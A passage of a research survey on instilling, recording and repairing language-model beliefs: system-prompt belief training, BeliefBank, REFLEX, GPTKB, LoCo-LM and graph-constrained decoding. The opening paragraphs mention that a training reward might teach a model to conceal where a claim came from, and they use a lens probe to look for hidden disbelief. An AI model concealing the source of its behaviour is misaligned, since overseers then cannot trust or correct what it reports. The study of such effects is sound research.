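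The trained model also gave up a claim more easily when challenged than a model trained by SDF on that claim alone. After two rebuttals, the trained model still asserted the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt raised this to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this reward could simply teach the model to conceal where the claim came from. The larger Qwen3.6 27B followed the claim in about 90% of replies, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%, so it was mostly following instructions.

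To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into words. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong" just after the model read the claim. The original model averaged 0.53 such words for false claims and 0.01 for true ones, while the trained model averaged 0.01 for both. However, training also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3. The model may therefore have become less inclined to register any falsehood in its system prompt, without necessarily believing each one.

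Their comparison also showed a side effect of ordinary SDF. They asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 1% of being real. Models trained by SDF on a single false claim gave them 34%, and the model trained to believe its prompt gave them 12%. All the models still recognised real things. Each single-claim model was trained on 10,000 synthetic documents, apparently without web texts. Slocum and colleagues did mix in web texts, so their method might have a smaller side effect.

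## Drawing out a model's beliefs as a graph and repairing contradictions: BeliefBank, REFLEX and GPTKB

Researchers use editing and synthetic documents to try to give a model a chosen belief. They also use graphs to record what a model already believes. They ask it many questions, write the answers as linked statements or triples, and look for contradictions. Some systems then correct the answers that fit worst with the others.

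### Flipping the cheapest answers: BeliefBank

Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021, correctly answers yes when asked whether a pine is a plant, but also when asked whether it is a vertebrate. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built a store for such answers and a way to correct them.

BeliefBank stores each of a model's answers as a sentence, a label of true or false, and the model's confidence. It also holds weighted constraints, such as that a dog has a tail or that nothing is both a bird and a fish. When the answers break a constraint, a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) solver searches for the set of labels that minimizes the total weight of broken constraints. The model's own answers count as constraints too, so flipping a confident answer adds more weight to the total than flipping a less confident one.

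In the pine example, the solver could flip either "a pine is a plant" or "a pine is a vertebrate". Flipping the first would conflict with Macaw's answer that a pine is a tree, since all trees are plants. Flipping the second breaks fewer constraints, so the solver does that.

A second mechanism puts earlier answers into the prompt. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included the fact that a swallow is not a fish.

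For their test, Kassner and colleagues took 1,836 implications from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge, and checked them by hand. Another 776 constraints state that related categories exclude each other. The questions covered 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. Most of the statements are false, so the researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of accepted statements that are true) and recall $R$ (the share of true statements that the model accepts). Macaw had a recall of about 98% but a precision of only about 54%, which gives

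$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.70.$$

It accepted nearly everything, including "a poodle is a bathroom".

Consistency was the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied. A constraint such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" applies only if the system accepts that X is a dog. The solver raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8% and consistency from 72.5% to 96.0%. Reminders in the prompt raised F1 to 79.5% alone and to 86.6% with the solver.

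Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how the test was made. Kassner and colleagues labelled some statements by hand and derived the other labels from the same constraints that the solver used to correct the model. ChainEdit's rules similarly supplied answers to its test questions. Macaw also accepted almost any statement as true, which produced errors that are easy to catch with constraints about mutually exclusive categories.

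The solver also introduced new mistakes. Macaw correctly classified "a rat is a cat" as false, but it classified the statements that rats have tails and catch mice as true. The constraints include weak backward rules, such as that anything with a tail is a dog, a cat or one of several other animals. Together, these rules outweighed the correct answer, so the solver changed "a rat is a cat" to true.

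People had to select and check BeliefBank's constraints. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, which replaces them with the output of a second model, trained to detect whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In one example, the first model's most probable answer for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The second model classifies these answers as contradictory, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the first model's next most probable answer, Kabul.

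On nearly the same questions about animals and plants, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1% to 91.4% and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. The hand-made constraints raised F1 only to 86.2%, so constraints can be useful even when people don't write them.

### Rules from the model itself: REFLEX

BeliefBank and ConCoRD mostly compare answers to questions that someone has already chosen to ask. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had the model supply the relevant statements and rules as well. Their system, REFLEX, builds a belief graph for each multiple-choice question. One question asks whether heating ice changes its chemical make-up, leaves a puddle or makes it even colder. REFLEX proceeds as follows:

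1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "Heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. It asks the model for statements that would together imply this one. The model offers "Heating ice will cause the ice to melt" and "Melting will result in a puddle".
3. It asks for support for those statements in turn, down to a fixed depth.
4. It adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. Further rules require at least one option to be true and discourage more than one.
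5. It asks the model whether each statement is true and whether each set of supporting statements really implies its conclusion, and records the model's confidence.
6. A MaxSAT solver finds the cheapest way to remove the contradictions.

Step 5 is needed because a model may generate a reason that it rejects when asked directly. In the ice example, the model accepted both supporting statements and the rule linking them to the conclusion that heating ice leaves a puddle, but denied the conclusion. The solver flipped that answer, which gave the right option.

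Keeping the model's answer to a statement $s$ costs nothing, while flipping it costs $c_s$, the model's confidence in the answer after some rescaling. Breaking a rule $r$ costs $c_r$. The solver minimises

$$\sum_{s\ \text{flipped}} c_s + \sum_{r\ \text{broken}} c_r.$$

Suppose the model holds A true, at a cost of 9 to flip, and B false, at a cost of 2. It also accepts the rule "A implies B", which costs 5 to break. There are four possible assignments:

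| A | B | What has to change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | The rule is broken | 5 |
| True | True | B is flipped | 2 |
| False | False | A is flipped | 9 |
| False | True | Both are flipped | 11 |

The solver flips B. If the penalty for flipping B were 6 instead of 2, keeping both answers and breaking the rule would give the lowest total penalty. REFLEX would then remove the rule from the graph, so the final graph would contain no broken rules.

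Suppose that A is false and the model was right about B. The repair then removes the record's one contradiction but increases its errors from one to two. If B implies another statement C, which the model denies with little confidence, the solver may flip C too.

In one test question, the model assigned high confidence to two false claims, that river deltas are a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir can always provide fresh water. Its answer that river deltas can't always provide fresh water was correct, but the solver changed it to match the two false claims. Consistent answers can therefore still be false, which matters even more when nobody can check them.

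### More consistent, but no more accurate

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX with Entailer, a model with 11 billion weights that can generate and assess such statements. The questions came from three existing datasets, and a typical graph had more than 350 nodes. The scores are in per cent:

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
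| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

REFLEX made the answers more consistent but not noticeably more accurate, since the largest change in accuracy was about five questions. BeliefBank's constraints added correct information from outside the model, whereas REFLEX gets its rules from the same model that gives the answers. Those rules can reveal a contradiction but add no independent evidence about which belief is right. They can still help if the model is more confident when it is right, as it was about melting ice.

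Many of the contradictions were between a statement and its negation. Removing the rules that link statements to their negations lowered consistency on EntailmentBank from 96.1% to 90.4%, while removing the implications lowered it only to 93.8%. Problems with the word "not" also appeared in the small model trained on a fully known world and in the audits of edited models.

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked a needed rule. For instance, REFLEX concluded that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung, because its rules left out the fact that people have two. In another 30% or so, the solver failed to correct a false belief. Bad rules caused about 10% of the failures. In one such rule, the premises were "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and that breathing is a kind of movement, and the conclusion was that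 some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

### A corrected record and an unchanged model

BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX repair a record of a model's answers without changing the model's weights. As with edits stored outside a model, anyone who queries the model without the record still gets the old answer.

For this reason, both papers by Kassner and colleagues attribute the corrected beliefs to the larger system, made up of the model, the record and the solver. That is reasonable if people always use the whole system. A user of REFLEX can see which statements led the system to its answer, but Kassner and colleagues do not claim that the model inside it reasoned the same way.

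One proposal is to pass the repaired beliefs back to the model by finetuning or editing. This would run into the problems described in earlier sections, since an edited model may repeat a correction without using it. Researchers have also changed models' weights by training them directly on constraints like BeliefBank's.

The tests of these three systems date from 2021 to 2023. One model tested accepted "a poodle is a bathroom", so it is a poor guide to how current models behave. Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to help newer models such as ChatGPT but had not tested it on them. Stronger models probably make fewer blatant errors for a solver to catch, but they could also write better rules, so it is hard to predict whether the benefit would shrink or grow.

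Later systems still use an external record. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) deals with a series of questions about one case file. After each answer, the model translates its commitments into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether all the commitments so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a conflicting set, which the system uses to guide a local repair. This is more practical than BeliefBank for new subjects because the formulas come from the case itself and not from a fixed list of constraints about animals, but it relies on the model to translate its own answers correctly.

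*Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a system that stores beliefs and logs every revision, again without changing the model. The system looks for an answer in the store first, then asks the model, then searches other sources, and finally tries to derive the answer in one step from a table of rules. It records which method produced the answer. To estimate how firmly the model holds a new fact, it generates eight more answers to the same question and counts how many agree with the first. This count comes closer to the working definition of belief used here than a single yes or no does.

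### Writing out a whole model: GPTKB

The belief graphs above each cover one question or a few dozen animals and plants. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to write out everything a model knows as a single graph. They call the result GPTKB (KB for "knowledge base") but say "belief base" would be an equally good term, because many of the entries are wrong.

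GPTKB began by asking GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who described linked documents in 1945. The model returned triples, including one for his affiliation with MIT. GPTKB then asked the model which objects in these triples were named entities, requested facts about each of those, and repeated the process. Within three steps, it reached entities such as the Manhattan Project and the Boston Tea Party.

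After ten rounds, the program had queried the model about 5.8 million entities and obtained facts about 2.9 million of them. A second stage merged duplicates. Combining relations with similar names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", reduced the number of relations from 788,000 to 567,000.

Two later versions of GPTKB used stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extracted a new graph from GPT-4.1, and *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined that graph in detail. For the third version, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to produce the facts and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to disambiguate the names.

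| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,000 | $6,992 |
| Sampled triples judged true | 31% | 75% | 92.8% |

The third version, GPTKB 2.0, is smaller but better organised. Earlier versions identified an entity by its name alone, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* became one entry. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity an identifier and a short description. When a new triple mentions Munich, GPT-5-mini is used to check the triple against the descriptions of similar entries and either match it to one of them or mark it as new. For example, an actor's notable work called "Munich" can't be a city, so it gets its own entry. In manual checks, 98 of 100 merges under the same name were correct,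 as were 91 of 100 merges under different names.

Such mix-ups affect any conclusion about what the model believes. A version of the graph built on names alone listed 365 Eurozone members, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 and the true number is 21. Most of the 365 came from how the program handled names, so they aren't evidence that the model believes the Eurozone has hundreds of members.

### How many of the triples are true?

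The three tests were different, so the rise from 31% to 92.8% may not reflect rapid progress. In the first, Llama 3.1 70B compared each of 1,000 triples with five snippets from a web search. It classified 31% as supported by the snippets, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. The snippets may simply not have mentioned the "plausible" triples.

*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used a judge program that could search the web and saw a description of the subject. When the descriptions were removed, the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%, and the share judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. Without a description, the judge may check a fact about the film *Munich* against pages about the city. The 80.0% is therefore probably the better figure to compare with the 75% for v1.5, although the judges still differed. Human checkers labelled 200 triples and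 found 94.5% true and 2.0% false.

The choice of model matters. In the 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison, with about 20,000 entities per model and the same kind of check. Web pages supported 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% of those from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% of those from GPT-4o.

Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% for GPT-4.1 with its score of 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They argue that such tests cover only what their designers thought to ask. This is a good reason to extract facts without a fixed set of questions, but multiple-choice questions are also easier because the right answer is among the options.

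To study the errors in GPTKB v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples that they couldn't verify. In 32 of them, the object was wrong but usually related to the right one. In one triple, William McKinley, who died in 1901, is the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. Nine others had odd relations, which probably arose when the program merged relations with similar names.

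### One-sided marriages

If Alice is married to Bob, Bob is married to Alice. But of the 318,000 triples about spouses in the first GPTKB, only 8,000 appear in both directions. In v1.5, 16% of the marriage triples and 23% of the sibling triples appear in both directions.

Under the open-world assumption, a missing triple isn't a contradiction. The model may encode Bob's marriage but have left it out when listing facts about him. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages recorded for only one spouse and asked GPT-4.1 directly who the other spouse was married to. It gave the expected name in only 9 cases, a different answer in 78 and no answer in 13.

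They conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. The test doesn't quite show this, because they asked the model to recall a name, not to say whether marriage is symmetric. Some of the original marriages may also be invented. If Bob was never married to Alice, the model is right not to name her when asked about Bob. Checking which of the 100 marriages were real would help separate failures of recall from false facts.

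A reasoner could use one rule to add the missing spouse triples to the graph almost instantly. If the original triple was false, this would copy the error to a second person, as REFLEX did with river deltas. The completed graph would also be a less accurate record of the model's beliefs, because the model would still fail to name Alice when asked about Bob.

Other inconsistencies come from the way the program built the graph. It merged "founder" with "founder of", so some companies appeared to be the founders of the people who had founded them. It also failed to distinguish people from characters based on them. In the musical *Hamilton*, the character Alexander Hamilton has a wife, Eliza, but when the program queried the model about her separately, it got a description of the historical person.

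### A different prompt, a different graph

According to the GPTKB prompt, very popular subjects may have 50 to 100 or more facts, but less popular ones perhaps only 5 or 10. In the finished graph, entities cluster at 10 facts (860,000 entities) and 50 facts (66,000 entities). Both numbers appear in the prompt, so how much knowledge the model appears to have about a subject depends partly on the prompt's wording.

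Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their graph depends on the prompt, and treat it as a lower bound on what the model knows. Only the number of correct triples is a lower bound, because the total also includes invented facts and duplicates.

Even the same prompt gives varying results. When Hu and colleagues asked for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 replies contained about 21 triples each and another 32 averaged 38. Within the first group, two replies shared about two thirds of their triples.

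Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, measured how such differences add up over a whole graph. They restricted the procedure to small subjects such as ancient Babylon and ran it ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, at the setting that always favours the most probable token. Each run found about 1,700 entities, but on average two runs shared only a third of all the entities that either had found, so about half of the entities in one run also appeared in the other. The runs differed partly because a run that misses one entity also misses any that can be reached only through it. If a run never mentions the entity that leads to Tushratta, an ancient king, the procedure never queries the model about him.

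Starting from a different entity or adding randomness made little further difference, but changing the language of the prompt had a large effect. The Turkish run found 412 entities and the Russian run 6,016. The researchers stopped the Italian run after four days, at 11,759 entities, because it kept producing slight variations on the same names. Some other models didn't finish either, including Llama 4 Scout, which had generated 440,000 entities about Babylon, many of them invented or irrelevant.

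Giordano and Razniewski did not vary the wording of the prompt within one language. The two studies of Macaw hint at how much wording might matter. Both used the same size of model and nearly the same facts about animals and plants, but Macaw's uncorrected F1 was 69.3% in one and 83.1% in the other. Differently worded questions may explain the gap, though neither study tested this.

The later paper *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses the more cautious term "stated knowledge" for what a model produces when asked to tell everything it knows about a subject. Its benchmark covers 10,000 entities and examines prompt format, among other factors.

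One simple way to make the graph more stable is to keep only what appears in several runs. When Giordano and Razniewski kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs of a set, the share with a close match in another such set rose from 58.3% to 75%. For their published graphs, they kept triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs. A triple that recurs is a better candidate for a belief than one that appears once, but all ten runs used the same prompt, so the model might still answer a reworded prompt differently.

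## Building logical rules into training and decoding: LoCo-LM and graph-constrained reasoning

BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX correct a record of a model's answers after it gives them. Developers can also apply logical rules earlier, by training the model on the rules or by blocking, during decoding, tokens that would break them.

### A penalty for breaking a rule

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, took the first approach. They call their models LoCo-LMs, short for "logically consistent". They ask the model yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a daffodil a flower?", and treat the probability of "yes" as the model's degree of belief. Training then minimises the semantic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the answers satisfy a rule. If $p_j$ is the probability of "yes" to question $j$, and $z$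 is a list of answers with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sum_{z\ \text{satisfies the rule}}\ \prod_j p_j^{z_j}(1-p_j)^{1-z_j}.$$

The product assumes that the answers are independent, so the chance of two answers together is the product of their separate chances.

Let A be "a daffodil is a flower" and B "a daffodil is mortal", and let the rule be that A implies B. Suppose P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.4. The rule fails only if A is true and B is false, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. It therefore holds with probability 0.46, and the loss is 0.78. Raising P(B) to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.09. Lowering P(A) to 0.1 instead cuts it to 0.06, so the loss is slightly lower when the model gives a low probability to the true statement that a daffodil is a flower. The rule alone can't determine which of the two probabilities is wrong.

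The loss is initially about one and a half times as sensitive to P(B) as to P(A), so training would probably change P(B) more than P(A). This is similar to how REFLEX's solver tends to flip the less confident answer.

Calanzone and colleagues settle which answer is right by adding known facts to the rule. If the training data label A as true, the rule is satisfied only when both statements are true. The probability of that is 0.36, which gives a loss of 1.02. Raising P(B) to 0.9 now cuts the loss to 0.21, while lowering P(A) to 0.1 increases it to 3.22. The loss is just −ln P(A) − ln P(B), which is what ordinary training on two true statements would minimise. Here the rule only supplies a label for B, which a reasoner could have done before training.

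Rules about many statements are harder to compute because n statements have 2ⁿ combinations of answers. A compiler can often find a shortcut. Take the rule that cats are animals and dogs are animals, applied to one creature. Five of the eight combinations satisfy it, but they fall into two groups. Either the creature is an animal, in which case the other answers don't matter, or it is none of the three. With probabilities $a$ for animal, $c$ for cat and $d$ for dog, the rule holds with probability

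$$a + (1-a)(1-c)(1-d).$$

For the rules in BeliefBank, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

### Pressure towards certainty

The independence assumption has a side effect, which van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) analyse in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. In their example, a network classifies a traffic light under the rule that red and green can't both be on. If the network treats the two lights as independent, the loss reaches zero only when the network assigns one of them zero probability of being on, even without evidence about which one is off. They prove that the same holds for rules in general. For "A implies B", the loss is zero only if P(A) = 0 or P(B) = 1.

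The loss penalizes uncertain beliefs even when they are coherent, which is awkward for a method meant to make beliefs coherent. Suppose a model gives 70% to "an albatross can fly" and 30% to "an albatross cannot fly". Those probabilities are consistent with each other. But the loss treats the two statements as independent, so the probability that exactly one is true comes out as 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the loss is −ln 0.58 ≈ 0.54. The penalty disappears only when the model is completely certain that one statement is true and the other is false.

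*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes the wider conclusion. It argues that van Krieken and colleagues used a non-standard version of the loss that omits negative examples, and it reports that assuming independence helps learning. LoCo-LM's training also appears to use only rules that should hold, without negative examples, so this defence doesn't clearly apply to it. Known facts reduce the problem because they often determine which confident answer is right, so the risk is greatest for statements that the training data don't settle.

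### From seven subjects to 85

Calanzone and colleagues first tested the method on Macaw, with 770 million weights, using BeliefBank's facts and rules. The training facts covered seven subjects, including an albatross, a computer and a daffodil. Applying 2,224 general rules to them produced 14,005 specific ones. The test used 12,636 facts about 85 other subjects. These are the results in per cent, with consistency defined as for BeliefBank:

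| Method | F1 on facts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw, no further training | 81 | 83 |
| Macaw with ConCoRD's solver | 91 | 91 |
| Ordinary training on 796 facts | 3 | 72 |
| The same facts with rules | 96 | 99 |
| Ordinary training on 75% of all 1,072 facts | 97 | 98 |

LoCo-LM beat the solver on both measures. It was also faster once trained, taking 2,405 seconds for the test compared with 3,669 for ConCoRD.

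The comparison with ordinary training is less impressive than it looks. Ordinary training on the 796 facts made Macaw call nearly everything false, which Calanzone and colleagues attribute to the data, where about 90% of the statements are false. But ordinary training on a random 75% of the facts, about as many, worked as well as the rules did, so the failure must depend on which facts the model saw. A more informative comparison would use a reasoner to derive the missing labels and train on them in the ordinary way.

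Training transfers to new subjects, but fairly narrowly. Calanzone and colleagues suspect the transfer happens because many of the new subjects resemble the old ones, as a sparrow resembles an albatross. The test also uses the same properties and general rules as training, so it doesn't show that the model can apply a rule it wasn't trained on.

### High accuracy without "not"

In the longer study, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained versions of Llama 2 7B on different kinds of rule. One version learned only that a statement and its negation must get opposite answers, another learned implications combined with known facts, and a third learned both. None of them was trained directly on reverse implication, which infers that the premise is false when the conclusion is false. For example, if an albatross is not a living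 thing, it is not an organism.

All columns but the last are in per cent. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | F1 on facts | Implication | Reverse implication | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27 | 45 | 47 | 34 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 47 | 69 | 81 | 13 | 44.9 |
| 7B, ordinary training | 21 | 42 | 30 | 10 | 116.9 |
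| 7B, negation rules | 22 | 50 | 72 | 48 | 62.2 |
| 7B, implication rules | 98 | 98 | 52 | 1 | 67.2 |
| 7B, both kinds | 75 | 79 | 84 | 82 | 62.2 |

The model trained on implications scored an F1 of 98% on facts, but it almost always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. If it accepted that an albatross is a bird, it also accepted that an albatross is not a bird. It had apparently learned to respond to "albatross" and "bird" while ignoring "not", like the edited models that wrote "English" after both "is" and "is not". By this report's working definition, a model that accepts both a claim and its denial doesn't believe the claim.

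Training on both kinds of rule largely fixed this, but F1 on facts fell to 75%. Calanzone and colleagues describe such trade-offs as normal when training has several objectives. They recommend training on the rules that matter for the intended use, or on all of them if in doubt.

The scores also vary widely with the wording of the prompt, which the averages don't show. The researchers tested four pairs of answer words and trained on two. For the model trained on negation rules, negation consistency was 92% with "true" and "false" and 100% with "yes" and "no". It was 1% with "correct" and "incorrect" and zero with "right" and "wrong", so the model had learned how to answer only certain prompts. The model trained on both kinds of rule scored between 76% and 91% with all four pairs.

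Perplexity rose by 19% for the combined model, although the paper states that the training does not harm fluency. Ordinary training did far more damage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper lists identical perplexity before and after training, so the researchers may not have measured it again.

Two further tests measured transfer. In one, the researchers trained Llama 2 on facts about six general entities, such as dogs and boats, then tested it on 432 specific entities that should inherit the same properties. F1 rose from 21% to 72% and implication consistency from 41% to 80%, but reverse-implication consistency fell from 84% to 59%.

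The other test used EntailmentBank, whose statements form longer chains of inference. The model trained on implications scored 98% for consistency at every depth, whereas the original model fell from 87% on the shortest chains to 63% on the longest. But every statement in this test is true, and when the permitted answers were "yes" and "no", the trained model answered "yes" 2,557 times, never answered "no", and gave 78 invalid answers. A model that accepts every statement can't violate an implication, so this result isn't evidence of reasoning. This can't explain the BeliefBank result, because most statements there are false and accepting them all would give a low F1.

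### Rules about the text itself

LoCo-LM can compute its loss exactly because each statement has its own question and a one-word answer. An exact calculation is much harder for a rule about a whole generated passage, such as a ban on certain words. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the exact probability that the passage satisfies the rule is a sum over every possible passage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ passages of 20 tokens. Even finding the probability of a particular token at a later position requires summing over every sequence that could precede it.

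Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, avoid the full sum by looking only near a passage that the model has actually generated. They change one token at a time, keep the others fixed, and compute how probable each alternative is. They then treat the positions as independent. If $y$ is the generated passage, $y_{-i}$ is everything in it except token $i$, and $\tilde y$ is a nearby passage, the approximate probability is

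$$\tilde p_y(\tilde y) = \prod_i p(\tilde y_i \mid y_{-i}).$$

The pseudo-semantic loss uses this in place of the exact probability, so the compiled shortcuts work again.

To apply this to the rule about cats and dogs, suppose the model writes three answers in a row, saying whether a creature is a cat, a dog and an animal. It generates "yes, no, yes", which has probability 0.4, and changing any one answer gives a sequence with probability 0.1. With the other two answers fixed, the probability of "yes" is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for cat, 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for dog and 0.8 for animal. The shortcut gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.83 as the probability that the rule holds. The exact figure is 0.80 if the sequences that break the rule have a total probability of 0.2. The approximation is close here, but it could be poor if the model often wrote sequences very unlike the sample.

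Ahmed and colleagues tried the loss on Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, where it raised the share of correct solutions from 22.4% to 28.2%. They also used it to make GPT-2 less likely to write toxic text, with a ban on a list of offensive words as the only rule. Given 25 attempts per prompt, the original model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 34.1% of prompts. Finetuning it on its own non-toxic text lowered this to 14.1%, and adding the loss lowered it to 9.8%. Adding the loss did not worsen perplexity compared with finetuning alone.

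When they also tried blocking the listed words as the original model generated text, it still produced toxic continuations for 27.9% of prompts, because text can be offensive without containing a listed word. Adding the same block to the finetuned model gave 10.7%, slightly worse than training with the loss and blocking nothing. The comparison suggests that training on a rule can change more than the outputs the rule covers, though these are small models and none of the rules came from a knowledge graph.

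### Blocking every path outside the graph

Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, compare two ways of making classifiers follow rules generated by language models. One uses the semantic loss, which penalizes rule-breaking outputs during training and so makes them less likely. The other adds a final layer that makes them impossible by giving them zero probability and rescaling the rest. If a mistaken rule excludes a correct answer, the layer can never give that answer, whereas the loss only biases training against it.

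The usual way to block certain outputs from a language model is to use a prefix tree, or trie, which stores texts so that those with the same beginning share a branch. At each step, the program sets the log-probability of every token that would not continue a stored text to minus infinity, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) cites GENRE, a 2021 system that used a trie to make a model write only the names of known entities.

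Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, store paths through a knowledge graph instead of names. One question in their tests is "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?", and the system handles it as follows:

1. It finds Niall Ferguson in Freebase, a public knowledge graph, and collects every path of up to two triples that starts from him.
2. It writes each path as text, splits it into tokens and stores it in a prefix tree.
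3. A language model trained for this task writes a path. After "Niall Ferguson → children →", it can choose only a child listed in the graph. It picks Thomas Ferguson, then "parents", then Ayaan Hirsi Ali.
4. The block ends, and the model freely writes a candidate answer, "Ayaan Hirsi Ali".
5. The system keeps the ten most probable combinations of path and answer. A general model, such as ChatGPT, reads them and gives the final answer.

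Without the block, the same model wrote a path that isn't in the graph. It went from Ferguson through a child called Mabel Rose Ferguson to Alyssa Mastromonaco, whom the model gave as its answer.

The correct path doesn't prove the answer, though. A child's other parent may be a former wife, or someone the father never married. The graph presumably also contains a path from Ferguson to Thomas and back to Ferguson as the parent, which is equally valid but useless here. The model still has to choose a path that answers the question.

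### How much the block contributes

Luo and colleagues tested the system on two sets of questions about Freebase, WebQSP and the harder CWQ. A hit requires only one correct answer among those given, so F1 is the stricter measure. The scores are in per cent:

| Method | WebQSP hits | WebQSP F1 | CWQ hits | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 | 30.2 |
| Strong earlier method that retrieves paths | 90.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
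| Graph-constrained, with ChatGPT | 92.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| Graph-constrained, with GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 61.7 |

The graph helped ChatGPT greatly, but retrieving paths and putting them in the prompt helped nearly as much. The new system's F1 score is at most 1.3 points higher than the earlier method's.

Most of the system's success comes from training the model to choose paths. When an untrained Llama 3.1 8B wrote the paths, the block still guaranteed that each one was in the graph, but the system scored only 28.3% for hits on WebQSP. ChatGPT scored twice as high without a graph, so irrelevant paths probably misled the system. With a trained model of only half a billion weights, the system reached 87.5%.

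Removing the block from the trained model lowered its hit rate on WebQSP but barely changed it on CWQ. On CWQ, however, the share of correctly answered questions with a reasoning path that exists in the graph fell from 100% to 48.1%. The 100% follows from the design, since the block prevents the model from writing any other kind of path, but the guarantee is still useful to someone who wants to inspect the evidence behind an answer.

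The block also makes it easy to change the facts. Luo and colleagues switched to a graph of everyday knowledge and then to a medical one without retraining the model. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 79% to 85% on everyday questions and from 64% to 66% on medical ones. Each test had only 100 questions, so the medical gain amounts to two questions. Correcting a triple would also change the available paths once someone rebuilt the tree, but the old fact would remain in the model's weights, as with other edits stored outside a model.

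### A valid path to a wrong answer

Luo and colleagues say their system has "zero hallucination", by which they mean only that every path is in the graph. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction more generally, separating methods that filter or block a model's options from checks that its output is correct.

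The system can follow the graph and still answer wrongly. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, it followed a valid path from one of her government positions to its jurisdiction and answered "Queensland", but the right answer was the district of South Brisbane. When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the television series *Coronation Street*, it answered "Ken Barlow", because the graph didn't include the actor. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can contain false facts, which the system would then present as valid reasoning. The block also ends before the model writes its candidate answer, so neither that answer nor the general model's final one has to match the path.

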